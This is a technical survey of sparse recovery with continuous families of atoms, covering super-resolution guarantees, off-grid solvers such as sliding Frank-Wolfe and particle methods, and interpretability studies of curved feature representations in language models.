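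When atoms have different signs, less noise doesn't always help. Duval and Peyré proved that, with low-pass measurements, a BLASSO solution never contains a positive and a negative atom less than 1/(2f_c) apart, whatever the data. MUSIC and related methods don't have this restriction. According to Denoyelle and colleagues, numerical and theoretical work suggests that these methods tolerate noise of order Δ^(2N−1) for weights of any sign, though they don't apply to general families of atoms. Where the atomic norm works, it can be more accurate. *Approximate Support Recovery of Atomic Line Spectral Estimation* (2016) reports two-tone tests in which the atomic norm always outperformed MUSIC, by a larger margin when the tones were closer.

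Moitra (2014), in *Super-resolution, Extremal Functions and the Condition Number of Vandermonde Matrices*, proved a guarantee for another classical method, the matrix pencil. The method arranges the samples in two Toeplitz matrices, one shifted by a single sample, and finds the frequencies by solving a generalized eigenvalue problem. It doesn't require a convex program, but the user must supply the number of tones.

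How much this method amplifies noise depends on the condition number κ of the matrix whose columns are the true tones. A value near 1 means that the columns are almost perpendicular. Moitra showed that

κ² ≤ (f_c + 1/Δ − 1)/(f_c − 1/Δ − 1) whenever f_c > 1/Δ + 1.

With f_c = 32, κ is at most 1.8 at a separation of 2/f_c and at most 5.6 at 1.1/f_c. Above the threshold, the errors in frequencies and weights shrink polynomially as the noise decreases, whatever the signs of the weights. The method therefore needs only about half the separation that the noisy guarantees for the convex programs above require.

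Below the threshold, even slight noise can prevent any method from recovering the atoms. If f_c is less than (1 − ε)/Δ, there are two different signals, each with N atoms at least Δ apart, whose data differ by an amount exponentially small in εN. This is consistent with the result for positive clusters, where the tolerable noise is a power of Δ, because the exponent grows with N and is already 39 for 20 atoms in one cluster.

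### Weights that are too small

The penalty that suppresses noise also shrinks the weights. It reduces the weight of a lone unit-length atom by λ, as shown earlier, and the weight of a lone tone, whose length is √n, by λ/n. With 64 samples and λ = 28σ, the tone's weight is too small by about 0.44σ. If the frequency were known, least squares would have a random error of about 0.125σ, so most of the error here comes from the penalty.

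When atoms overlap, the penalty also moves them. For the pair at 0° and 60° with weights of 1, λ = 0.1 moves the atoms to 0.8° and 59.2° and shrinks their weights to 0.97, even without noise.

The usual correction is to keep the recovered positions θ̂₁, …, θ̂_K, discard the weights, and choose new ones that minimize

‖y − c₁a(θ̂₁) − … − c_K a(θ̂_K)‖²

without a penalty. Bhaskar and colleagues applied this correction in their experiments.

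In the example with two atoms, refitting the weights raises them from 0.97 to 0.99. They don't reach 1 because the positions are still slightly wrong, and correcting the positions requires adjusting them together with the weights. Refitting can also make a poor set of atoms worse, because it removes the shrinkage from spurious atoms too, and if two recovered atoms are nearly parallel, a little noise can give them large weights of opposite sign.

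## Can finer grids or movable atoms replace the semidefinite program?

The exact semidefinite program needs atoms that are tones or fixed linear combinations of a tone's samples, and the computation it requires grows quickly. Denoyelle, Duval and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Sliding Frank-Wolfe Algorithm and its Application to Super-Resolution Microscopy* that the computation required by interior-point solvers is polynomial in f_c^(2d), where d is the number of parameters per atom. Doubling f_c multiplies f_c^(2d) by 4 for one parameter and by 64 for three. The alternatives either return to a finite list of atoms and try to limit the error this introduces, or keep a few atoms and move them continuously.

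### Why a fine grid returns pairs

Gaussian bumps are a good test case because they have no exact semidefinite program. Two unit-norm bumps have inner product e^(−d²/2), where d is the curve-length distance from the section on separation. The test uses a grid of such bumps with spacing h. The signal y is a single bump of weight c at distance uh from the nearest grid point, so u is at most ½.

The two grid atoms on either side of the true bump, with weights c(1 − u) and cu, fit y far better than the nearest one alone. At h = 0.2 and u = ½, the nearest atom misses 10% of the signal's length and the pair misses only 0.7%. The total weight is nearly the same in both cases, so the penalty does little to discourage the pair. If the weights can't be negative, the LASSO on a fine grid returns approximately

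c(1 − u) − λ/2 and cu − λ/2,

as long as both numbers are positive. The farther atom drops out only if λ is at least 2uc. With λ = 0.1c, this requires u ≤ 0.05, so a bump at a random position produces a pair nine times out of ten. The spacing h doesn't appear in this condition, so a finer grid doesn't make pairs any rarer.

The optimality conditions explain why the LASSO can place two spikes around one true atom. In the BLASSO, the correlation between the residual and the atoms may not exceed λ anywhere, so near a true atom it touches λ at a single peak. The LASSO enforces this limit only at grid points. The correlation can then rise slightly above λ between two neighboring grid points and equal λ at both, and both points receive weight. According to Denoyelle and colleagues, Duval and Peyré showed that in a small-noise regime, as the grid spacing tends to zero, LASSO solutions contain pairs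 of spikes around the true ones.

A common fix is to replace each cluster of atoms with one atom at its centre of mass. In the example with c = 1, u = 0.25 and λ = 0.1, the pair has weights of 0.70 and 0.20, so its centre of mass is 0.22 of a cell from the nearest grid point. The true distance is 0.25, so this is close enough for most purposes. Denoyelle and colleagues note that this fix removes many false atoms but is hard to analyse and can be unstable. For example, when two true atoms are only a few cells apart, it may be unclear which grid atoms belong to which cluster.

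Fine grids also slow down the solver. For two neighbouring bumps, the matrix of inner products has eigenvalues 1 + e^(−h²/2) and 1 − e^(−h²/2), whose ratio is about 4/h². That is 100 at h = 0.2 and 10,000 at h = 0.02. After k iterations, the error in the objective falls only as 1/k for the simplest LASSO solvers and as 1/k² for accelerated ones. Both eventually converge faster, but they can take a long time to reach that stage on a badly conditioned problem.

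### Refining only where the atoms are

Most points of a fine grid are far from any true atom. In their work on finding directions of arrival, Malioutov, Cetin and Willsky therefore start with a coarse grid and refine it only around the atoms that received weight.

Suppose a recording has 64 samples and three well-separated tones, and the first grid has 128 frequencies. If each tone activates two neighbouring grid points, we can split the cell between them and the two adjacent cells into tenths, which adds 27 points per tone in each round. After three rounds, the local spacing falls from 1/128 to 1/128,000, and the dictionary grows to 371 atoms. A uniform grid with that spacing would have 128,000 atoms.

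The savings depend on the coarse solution being roughly right. If a weak atom receives no weight in the first round, the method adds no points near it, and later rounds may never find it. To guard against this, the method can compute the residual's correlation with atoms between the grid points and add a point wherever it exceeds λ. This takes much less computation than solving another LASSO. Local refinement doesn't solve the conditioning problem either, since the new atoms are almost parallel to their neighbours. There is little reason to keep refining once the grid spacing is well below the position error that the noise causes.

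### Atoms that slide within a cell

Another way to reduce the mismatch is to keep a coarse grid and give each grid atom a way to shift. Ekanadham, Tranchina and Simoncelli call their version continuous basis pursuit. Let θ_j be a grid point and Δ the width of its cell. For a small offset δ, the first-order expansion from the first section gives

c·a(θ_j + δ) ≈ c·a(θ_j) + cδ·a′(θ_j).

The right side contains the product of two unknowns, c and δ. Writing b = cδ makes it linear:

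c·a(θ_j) + b·a′(θ_j).

The dictionary now has two vectors per grid point, the atom and its derivative. The offset must stay inside the cell, so |δ| ≤ Δ/2. For c ≥ 0, this is the same as

|b| ≤ cΔ/2,

which is a convex constraint. The full problem is to minimize

½‖y − Σ_j (c_j a(θ_j) + b_j a′(θ_j))‖² + λ Σ_j c_j

subject to c_j ≥ 0 and |b_j| ≤ c_jΔ/2 for every j. The derivative carries no penalty of its own, but it can't appear without its atom. After solving the problem, one reads off each active atom's position as θ_j + b_j/c_j.

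The sign restriction is necessary for convexity. If c could be negative, the constraint would be |b| ≤ |c|Δ/2, which allows the points (c, b) = (1, Δ/2) and (−1, Δ/2) but not their midpoint (0, Δ/2). To handle signed weights, one can include a positive and a negative copy of each atom, each with its own derivative.

With Gaussian bumps and cells of width 0.2, the worst error of this first-order approximation is 0.7% of the bump's length, compared with 10% for the nearest grid atom. Reaching 0.7% with plain grid atoms would take about 14 times as many, while adding the derivatives only doubles the dictionary. Halving the cell width reduces the first-order error by a factor of 4.

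A second version replaces the tangent line with an arc. The grid atom and the two atoms at the edges of its cell determine a circle, and the method represents each shifted atom as a point on that circle. Halving the cell width cuts the error by a factor of about 8, because the arc passes through three points of the true curve. The arc is exact for the plain circle of hours in the first section. In the original paper's comparison on shifted waveforms, the arc gave a substantially better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than the tangent line, which did better than an ordinary grid.

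Off-grid sparse Bayesian inference uses the same first-order expansion but estimates the offsets statistically. It treats the weight at each grid point as a random number with its own unknown variance, and the offset as equally likely to lie anywhere in the cell. An expectation–maximization algorithm alternates between estimating the weights and updating the variances and offsets. Most of the variances shrink towards zero, which removes their atoms. The method also estimates the uncertainty of the remaining weights. Each round never makes the fitted variances and offsets less probable given the data, but the algorithm can stop at a local optimum. The error of the first-order expansion also remains unless one moves the grid.

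### When greedy selection is exact

Orthogonal matching pursuit, the greedy method from the first section, needs neither a grid nor an expansion. But it never changes a position after choosing it, so a wrong choice stays in the solution.

A criterion by Tropp, which Elvira and colleagues extend to continuous dictionaries, determines when every pick is right. Suppose the true atoms a(θ₁), …, a(θ_K) are linearly independent, and we approximate each other atom a(θ) as closely as possible by a combination of them. If the absolute values of the coefficients add up to less than 1 for every such θ, the method finds the K true atoms in K steps, whatever their weights in the signal. If the condition fails, the first pick is wrong for some signal weights.

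Smooth families almost never meet this condition. For a small shift ε, a(θ₁ + ε) is approximately a(θ₁) + εa′(θ₁). Let v₁, …, v_K be the weights in the best approximation of a′(θ₁) by the true atoms. The absolute weights for the shifted atom then add up to about

1 + εv₁ + |ε|(|v₂| + … + |v_K|).

If any of the v's is nonzero, this exceeds 1 for at least one sign of ε. So the condition holds only if the derivative at each true atom is perpendicular to all the true atoms. Two Gaussian bumps violate this at any separation, which is why the method's first pick was wrong in the earlier example.

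The kernels with a kink from the section on separation avoid the problem. Take two atoms from the family with kernel e^(−|θ − θ′|), at a distance D from each other. For an atom between them, at a distance s from the first, the weights in the best approximation add up to

cosh(D/2 − s)/cosh(D/2).

This total equals 1 at the two true atoms and is smaller everywhere between them. For D = 1, it falls to 0.89 at the midpoint. It is also below 1 for atoms outside the pair, because their correlation with the nearer true atom decays with distance.

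With several parameters per atom, recovery in K steps can fail even for these kernels. Elvira and colleagues prove that, under an extra condition on the positions, the method still finds K atoms with D parameters each in at most K^D steps, which is nine for three atoms with two parameters. They also show that for the multi-parameter version of the exponential kernel, a large enough separation restores recovery in K steps. These results are for infinite-dimensional signal spaces, whereas a finite set of smooth measurements needs a method that can correct its earlier picks.

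### Adding atoms and then moving them

Sliding Frank–Wolfe corrects them by alternating between a global search for one new atom and a local adjustment of all the atoms. It solves the BLASSO as follows:

1. Start with no atoms, so that the residual r equals y.
2. Find the θ at which |⟨a(θ), r⟩| is largest. If this value is at most λ, stop.
3. Add the atom a(θ) and refit all the weights by solving a small LASSO with the current atoms.
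4. Starting from this solution, adjust all the positions and weights together by gradient-based descent on the BLASSO objective.
5. Delete any atoms whose weight is zero, recompute r and return to step 2.

The final answer is provably optimal even though the local descent in step 4 isn't convex. At a stationary point of step 4, the residual's correlation with each atom in use equals λ times the sign of that atom's weight. When the test in step 2 also finds no correlation above λ elsewhere, the solution meets both optimality conditions of the BLASSO. The residual divided by λ is then the dual certificate, obtained without a semidefinite program.

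Denoyelle and colleagues illustrate the method with three positive spikes blurred by a Gaussian of width 0.05, with very little noise. The spikes have weights 1.3, 0.8 and 1.4 at positions 0.3, 0.37 and 0.7. The first two are so close that their blurred images merge into one peak at about 0.324. A purely greedy method would put an atom there and keep it. Sliding Frank–Wolfe also starts with an atom in the wrong place, and in the first two rounds the local descent hardly moves anything. After the algorithm adds the third atom, the descent shifts the positions and weights substantially, and the algorithm stops with the exact BLASSO solution after three rounds.

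The name comes from the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which minimizes a convex function by repeatedly mixing its current solution with one extreme point of the allowed set. For measures, the extreme points are single spikes, so each step adds an atom. Bredies and Pikkarainen had already applied this idea to measures and suggested moving the spikes as well. After k rounds, the basic algorithm's error in the objective is at most a constant times 1/k, but the algorithm surrounds each true atom with many slightly misplaced ones. Replacing the current solution with any better one preserves the 1/k bound, so the bound still holds when step 4 moves the atoms.

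Moving the atoms also gives a stronger guarantee. Suppose the BLASSO has a unique solution with N atoms, and let η be the residual's correlation function for this solution, divided by λ. Denoyelle and colleagues proved that if η meets the two requirements of the non-degenerate source condition at these atoms, the algorithm reaches the exact solution after finitely many rounds.

The proof follows the earlier argument about noise. Over the rounds, the current correlation function and its first two derivatives converge to those of η. Eventually step 4 leaves only one atom near each atom of the solution, so exactly N remain and the stopping test succeeds. The theorem doesn't bound the number of rounds, but the paper's experiments with little noise and a suitable λ took exactly N rounds.

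Finding the largest correlation in step 2 is the weak point because it is a non-convex problem. Denoyelle and colleagues evaluate the correlation on a grid and refine the best point with Newton's method. The grid only has to put the starting point on the slope of the highest peak, so its spacing doesn't limit the final accuracy, but its size still grows exponentially with the number of parameters. *Riemannian Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Models with unknown diagonal covariances* (Giard, De Castro and colleagues, 2026) covers data drawn from several bell-shaped clusters, where each atom has a mean and a width along every axis. Three-dimensional data therefore require six parameters per atom, and a grid with 50 values for each parameter would have about 16 billion points.

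Boyd, Schiebinger and Recht (2015), in *The Alternating Descent Conditional Gradient Method for Sparse Inverse Problems*, limit the total weight instead of penalizing it, and allow any smooth convex measure of error. In the local step, their algorithm alternates between updating the weights and the positions, while sliding Frank–Wolfe updates them jointly. The proof that sliding Frank–Wolfe terminates in finitely many steps requires this joint update. Boyd and colleagues prove a bound on their algorithm's convergence rate and show that it can run with bounded memory.

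The method needs only a(θ) and its derivative, so it applies to many problems. Boyd and colleagues report that it beat the previous best results on a fluorescence microscopy benchmark and matched the state of the art on two datasets for identifying dynamical systems. They also stress that in some applications the atoms matter more than the rebuilt signal. In radiation therapy, for example, the atoms are the beams to fire at the patient, and the signal is the resulting dose.

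Newtonized matching pursuit, which was designed for tones, has no penalty, so it doesn't shrink the weights. After each greedy pick, it refines the new frequency with Newton steps, then refines the earlier tones again. It accepts a Newton step only if the step reduces the residual, and it stops when the highest remaining correlation is no larger than noise alone would usually produce. Because it has no convex objective, it can't certify that no other set of tones would fit better.

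### Starting with many particles

Particle methods avoid the global search by starting with many atoms and moving all of them at once. Chizat (2019), in *Sparse Optimization on Measures with Over-parameterized Gradient Descent*, analyses a version called conic particle gradient descent. Each particle has a position θ_i and a positive weight w_i. (Signed weights again require a positive and a negative copy of every atom.) Define

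J′(θ) = λ − ⟨a(θ), r⟩,

which is the rate at which the objective changes when one adds weight at θ. Up to constants in the step sizes α and β, one version of the update is

w_i ← w_i · e^(−αJ′(θ_i)) and θ_i ← θ_i − β∇J′(θ_i).

A particle's weight grows if its correlation with the residual exceeds λ and shrinks otherwise, while its position moves towards higher correlation. For example, with α = 0.1 and a correlation that stays 0.2 above λ, the weight grows by 2% per step and doubles in about 35 steps.

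With few particles, this method can get stuck. If the signal contains two distant bumps and every particle starts near one of them, the slope of the correlation near the particles is almost unaffected by the other bump, so no particle moves towards it. Covering the parameter space more densely with particles makes this less likely.

Chizat states that if a continuous cloud of particles initially covers the whole parameter space and then converges, its limit is a global minimum of the BLASSO. If it converged to anything else, J′ would be negative in some region. The motion never leaves a gap in the cloud, so some weight would remain in that region, and the particles there would move towards still lower values of J′. Their weight would grow exponentially, which contradicts convergence.

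Chizat also proves a result for finitely many particles, which is all a computer can use. It assumes a unique sparse solution and a non-degeneracy condition much like the one for sliding Frank–Wolfe. If the initial particles are dense enough and the positions move slowly enough relative to the weights, gradient descent brings the objective close to its minimum. The remaining gap then shrinks by a constant factor per iteration, so each additional digit of accuracy takes about the same number of iterations. A fixed grid would need about ten times as many points per parameter for each digit.

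The number of particles needed for dense coverage grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With 20 particles along each axis, one parameter requires 20 particles, two require 400 and four require 160,000. Chizat shows that this growth is unavoidable under such general assumptions. The limit on how fast positions may move seems less important, since it wasn't needed in Chizat's experiments.

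As with the pairs on the fine grid, several particles usually end up around each true atom, and near the solution only the curvature of J′ pulls them together. For signed weights, this curvature is proportional to λ when λ is small. Without a penalty, the particles may fit the signal perfectly without merging.

The geometry of the family can help, as Giard and colleagues show for Gaussian mixtures. They divide the gradient in each parameter by its squared speed ‖∂a/∂θ‖², which for one parameter is the ‖a′(θ)‖² of the curve-length distance. Wide components change slowly with their mean, so their means take larger steps. In their experiments, this method coped better with too many initial components than the standard expectation–maximization algorithm. But when the components were too close together, even much more data improved recovery only slightly.

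### Creating and deleting particles

Instead of starting from a dense cloud of particles, the Fast Spawn&Prune algorithm keeps exploring as it runs. Each iteration updates the weights and positions as above, using estimates of J′ from random batches of data. It then draws one random point in the parameter space and adds a particle with a small weight there if the estimated J′ is negative or very close to zero. It may also delete a particle that has a small weight and lies where J′ is positive. Such deletions barely affect the objective and usually reduce it.

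In contrast to Frank–Wolfe methods, this requires no search for the highest correlation. Any point where extra weight would help is good enough. De Castro and colleagues proved that the best solution found in K iterations approaches the global minimum without any condition on the initial particles. For d parameters, the expected gap is at most of order

(log K / K)^(1/(2(2 + d))).

Ignoring the logarithm, halving this bound takes 64 times as many iterations for one parameter and 1,024 times as many for three. The theorem also uses batches of size K, so the amount of data processed grows with the square of K. The bound falls this slowly because the method explores at random, and the region where a new particle would help can be very small.

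The proof also assumes that the inner products of the atoms stay above a positive constant. Gaussian bumps in a bounded region satisfy this, but tones don't.

Actual performance can be much better than the bound. De Castro and colleagues tested the algorithm on 24,000 points from a two-dimensional mixture of 25 Gaussians, starting with 20 particles.

| Version | Final objective | Total weight (true value 1) | Final particles | Time |
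|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random batches, fixed set of particles | 0.00187 | 0.29 | 20 | 55 s |
| Random batches, with creation and deletion | 0.00026 | 0.98 | 39 | 65 s |
| All data, fixed set of particles | 0.00187 | 0.28 | 20 | 84 s |
| All data, with creation and deletion | 0.00043 | 0.78 | 10 | 62 s |

Creating and deleting particles reduced the objective in both cases, but neither run ended with 25 particles. The random-batch version used 39 particles to find every component except the smallest, which had a weight of only 0.0005. The number of surviving particles is therefore a poor estimate of the number of atoms unless one merges the particles afterwards.

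Deleting atoms can also be useful on its own. A neural network with one hidden layer is a weighted sum of units, so one can treat each unit as an atom with adjustable parameters. On a housing-price dataset, the random-batch version reduced such a network from 300 units to 60 and cut the training time from 265 to 159 seconds. The error on new data barely changed, from 0.393 to 0.392.

### What can replace the program

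The semidefinite program is still attractive for tones in short recordings because it needs no starting point or search over frequencies. For other smooth families with a few parameters, sliding Frank–Wolfe is the closest substitute, since it solves the same convex problem and can verify its answer. In microscopy, Chi and Ferreira Da Costa likewise use tailored solvers for the infinite-dimensional program.

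A better solver doesn't change the solution of the BLASSO, however. If two atoms are too close for a certificate to exist, sliding Frank–Wolfe and a particle method that reaches the global minimum will return the same wrong atoms as the semidefinite program. The weights also stay shrunk toward zero until one refits them.

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
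| Semidefinite program | Tones or fixed linear images of tones | Global optimum of the BLASSO | Large matrices, especially with several parameters |
| LASSO on a fine grid | Any family with few parameters | Global optimum on the grid, usually with pairs of atoms | Many nearly parallel atoms |
| Adaptive refinement | A coarse solution that finds every atom | Optimum on the final grid only | Several LASSO problems |
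| Continuous basis pursuit | Derivatives or arcs; separate copies for each sign | Global optimum of an approximate problem | Two or three vectors per grid point |
| Off-grid Bayesian inference | Derivatives and a noise model | Probability of the fit never falls | Repeated estimation of all the variances |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | A search for the highest correlation | Exact for special kernels with a kink | One search per atom |
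| Newtonized matching pursuit | Tones and the noise level | Residual never grows | One search per tone, plus Newton steps |
| Alternating descent | Derivatives and a limit on total weight | Convergence to the global optimum at a known rate | One search and one local descent per round |
| Sliding Frank–Wolfe | Derivatives and a reliable search | Error of order 1/k; finite termination if the certificate is non-degenerate | One search and one joint descent per round |
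| Conic particle descent | Derivatives and dense initial particles | Global optimum, with fast final convergence, if the solution is non-degenerate | Particles grow exponentially with the number of parameters |
| Fast Spawn&Prune | Derivatives and positive inner products | Global convergence from any start | Very slow guaranteed rate with many parameters |

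## Do features in neural networks lie on curves?

In every problem so far, we knew the formula for a(θ) from the application. For a neural network, we first have to ask whether its activations are built from any continuous family of atoms.

### A sum of points on curves

The claim is that an activation is a sum of one point from each of a few feature manifolds:

x = ρ₁a₁(z₁) + … + ρ_K a_K(z_K) + remainder.

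Here K features are present, and feature k has a value z_k, which could be a date or a colour. The unit vector a_k(z) traces out a curve or surface as z changes, and ρ_k > 0 is the feature's strength. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) starts from a hypothesis of this form. If a_k is the same for every z, the feature is a fixed direction, as in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, and its possible contributions form a ray from the origin. Both kinds of feature can occur together. The activation at "mardi" (Tuesday) in a French text, for example, might combine a point on a weekday curve with a multiple of a fixed direction for French.

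Together, the curves form a continuous dictionary in which θ specifies both the feature and its value. This model allows only one point from each curve, whereas a recording can contain several tones from the same family.

A curve is one-dimensional, because a single number locates a point on it, but the subspace it spans can have many more dimensions. A plain circle spans two, and the circle with a constant and two harmonics spans five. Finding a curve in the activations does not show that the network uses it, meaning that moving an activation along the curve changes the output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about features on a scale where reading a property off the activations ranks near the bottom. Claims near the top require an intervention and a measured change in behaviour.

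Modell and colleagues suggest why a curve might span extra dimensions. Later layers mostly read activations through inner products with fixed vectors, and each fixed vector w gives a function of z, the inner product of w with a_k(z). If the curve spans d dimensions, all these functions are linear combinations of the same d functions. A gentle arc in a plane is enough to read off z itself, but testing whether z is between 40 and 50 requires a function with a narrow peak, and therefore a curve that bends through more dimensions.

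### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that don't break up into single directions. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into two statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or if it is a mixture of cases that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. A circle is irreducible because each coordinate nearly determines the other.

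They grouped SAE directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the days of the week appeared in order around a circle in one group, as did the months and the years of the twentieth century in two others. These three groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of 1,000 on a score for irreducibility. The circles appeared in the second and third components, while the first mostly tracked the feature's strength, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

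To find out whether models use such circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 solved only 8 weekday problems and 10 month problems, so a model can have the circles without being able to do this arithmetic.

In the two larger models, they fitted a circle to the activations at the name of the day or month, moved the point to a different day or month, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation. They also moved the point to other angles and radii, and Mistral's answer followed the angle. A plane found from the SAE groups without labels worked nearly as well as one fitted to labelled days. At layer 8, the unlabelled plane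 put the new answer 2.01 ahead of the old one on the model's internal score, compared with 2.58 for the labelled plane.

Seven weekdays give only seven points, but there is some evidence of a continuum between them. Adding "very early" before the day moved Mistral's activation towards the previous day, and adding "very late" moved it towards the next. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples and couldn't tell whether few exist or their method had missed them.

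### Distances along the curve

Modell and colleagues replotted Mistral's days and months in three dimensions and found that the apparent circles also weave through the third component. Their main theorem concerns lengths. Suppose that for nearby values z and z′, a distance d apart, the cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function g(d²). Since a(z) and a(z′) are unit vectors,

‖a(z) − a(z′)‖² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d².

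Each small step in the value therefore produces a step along the curve that is √(−2g′(0)) times as long. This factor is constant, so it also applies to whole paths. This is the curve-length distance from the section on separation, but here we work in reverse and infer the network's scale for a concept from the measured lengths.

In GPT-2, for example, the order of years along the curve matched the calendar almost perfectly, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but more recent years were farther apart. Modell and colleagues then tried the scale log(2019 − year), since GPT-2 came out in 2019, and distances along the curve matched it with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. They chose this scale after an evenly spaced one had failed, so the fit is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it in advance.

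The correlation with the ordinary calendar was 0.97 for dates in the vectors that an OpenAI model returns for whole texts. Colours fitted a colour wheel less well. Most of these fits required keeping only the first few principal components, and the discarded components often had clear structure too. None of these tests shows whether a model uses the distances.

### Counting characters

The most complete case is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives pieces of words instead of characters, so it has to count the characters on the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

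Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged a language model's activations after an early layer for each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95% of their variance. A linear fit predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, but this doesn't show that a single direction represents the count, because a good linear fit only requires one coordinate of the curve to rise steadily with it.

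Two interventions show that the model uses the six-dimensional subspace. Deleting the subspace hurt the model's predictions substantially only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt with 42 characters on the last line, replacing the average activation for 42 with the average for another count, only within those six dimensions, changed whether the model broke the line.

The model also compares whole curves. An attention head brings in information from earlier positions, weighting them by inner products of transformed activations. Some heads rotate the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. This rotation raises the highest cosine similarity between points on the two curves from about 0.25 to almost 1. Such a head responds when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. One head alone would not distinguish 5 remaining characters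 from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

This method couldn't work with a single direction, because the inner product of two numbers on a line is their product, which doesn't peak where they match. Spacing 150 counts evenly along a ray would also make the longest vector 150 times as long as the shortest.

The curve's geometry resembles that of the tones. Averages for neighbouring counts are similar, but as the counts get farther apart, the cosine similarity becomes negative and then positive again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this "ringing" by taking unit vectors around a circle, each similar only to its neighbours, and projecting them onto the five dimensions that preserve the most similarity. By symmetry, those dimensions are a constant and two harmonics, so the projection gives the five-coordinate circle from the section on the atomic norm, up to a rescaling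 of its coordinates.

### What a plot of averages can show

Most of these pictures are PCA plots of averages, one for each value of a concept. If φ(z) is the concept's own contribution to the activation, then

average of x given z = φ(z) + average of everything else given z.

The last term is constant only if the rest of the activation is unrelated to z. Otherwise the plot also reflects other things that correlate with the concept.

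Symmetry alone can also produce a circle. Suppose a network stored the seven weekdays in seven nearly perpendicular directions, with slightly more similarity between adjacent days. PCA would place the days' averages at the corners of a regular heptagon, in the right order, but the plot would capture only slightly more than a third of their variance. Checking how much variance a plot leaves out is therefore important.

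Bassi and Tomar (2026) add in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* that averages reveal little about individual activations. If half the activations for a value lie in one place and half in another, their average lies between the two, where there may be no activations. They tested several ordered quantities in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B.

| Quantity | Components needed for 90% of the averages' variance | Probe score on new data |
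|---|---|---|
| Depth of nested brackets | 1 | 53–57% correct |
| Column in a table | 1 | 98–99.6% correct |
| Indentation of code | 2–3 | 94–95% correct |
| Row in a table | 1–4 | 75–82% correct |
| Order of magnitude of a number | 4–5, with no clear order | R² of 0.54–0.69 |

Bassi and Tomar found that one component explains 90% of the variance for brackets and columns, and they read this as a replication of the character-count curve. But that curve needs six components to explain 95% of the variance, whereas one component for 90% means that the averages lie close to a straight line. The bracket averages may be less ordered than a line suggests. In one layer of the smaller Gemma model, depth 0 has its own direction and depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, and a single outlying average can dominate the first component however the others are arranged. The bracket probes also scored at least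 99% on their training data, so they had largely overfitted.

When Bassi and Tomar replaced the top three components with those of another value, probe accuracy fell at least 28 times as much as with random directions. This shows where the information is, but not whether the model's output depends on it.

A plot of averages is still a good source of hypotheses. It can show the order of the values and suggest a subspace for interventions, as it did for the character counts.

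### Separating a concept from everything else

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, estimates φ without relying on the main directions of variance. The method searches for a function f of the concept's value that a linear readout of the activation can predict best:

minimize the average of (f(z) − ⟨w, x⟩ − b)² over f, w and b,

where f must have mean 0 and variance 1. It then finds the next-best function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Regressing the activations on each function f_k gives a direction u_k, and the estimated curve is

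φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + … + u_d f_d(z).

Modell applied this to Llama 2-7b, using the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and the names of 17,381 places in the United States. For time, the most predictable function was close to the year. After rotation, the first five functions picked out decades, with an R² of 0.34 to 0.44 on new titles. Many of the rotated functions for places picked out individual states.

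To test whether the model uses the curve, Modell added a large multiple of φ(z) to the activation at the end of a title and asked it for the release year. This made answers within two years of the target more likely, mostly in layers up to about 15, although the effect varied a lot with the target year. The estimate of the curve assumes that everything else in the activation is independent of the year. If science fiction were more common among later works, for example, part of a science-fiction direction could end up in the time curve.

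Arithmetic suits this problem because the related concepts can be listed in advance. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a shape that seems to represent the last digit might represent that product instead. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested 108 concepts in two-digit addition and multiplication at several layers of three models, always at the equals sign. Without preprocessing, the concept was decodable in 89% of 1,620 combinations of model, layer and concept. They also compared named shapes with a smooth baseline. In the 338 best-supported results, the shape was always either a torus or a ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes with the concept's value.

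They then removed the related concepts from the activations and fitted the shapes again. They counted a concept as the owner of its shape only if the evidence for that shape became stronger, which happened in 19% of 1,330 cases. In the other 81%, they counted the shape as inherited from related concepts, though intervening on an inherited shape changed the output about as often as intervening on an owned one.

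Intervening on the directions that a shape occupies (at most five) had about 61% of the effect of intervening on the full probe subspace, which typically had nine dimensions. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed every test, but this count is strict because a case had to clear four thresholds, and inheritance is expected for a concept that other concepts fully determine. The interventions also acted on whole subspaces instead of moving activations along the shape, so they don't show that the shape itself matters.

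### The case for discrete atoms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a finite list of fixed directions may be enough to describe activations. They assume that every activation is a combination of at most K atoms with non-negative weights, and that no combination of up to 2K atoms comes close to cancelling out. The second assumption is one half of the restricted isometry property from the first section. They prove that if every set of K atoms occurs together with sufficiently varied weights, no other dictionary of the same size describes all activations with K atoms each. No exact dictionary can use fewer than K atoms for every activation, and an exact dictionary with fewer atoms in total needs at least 2K for some activations.

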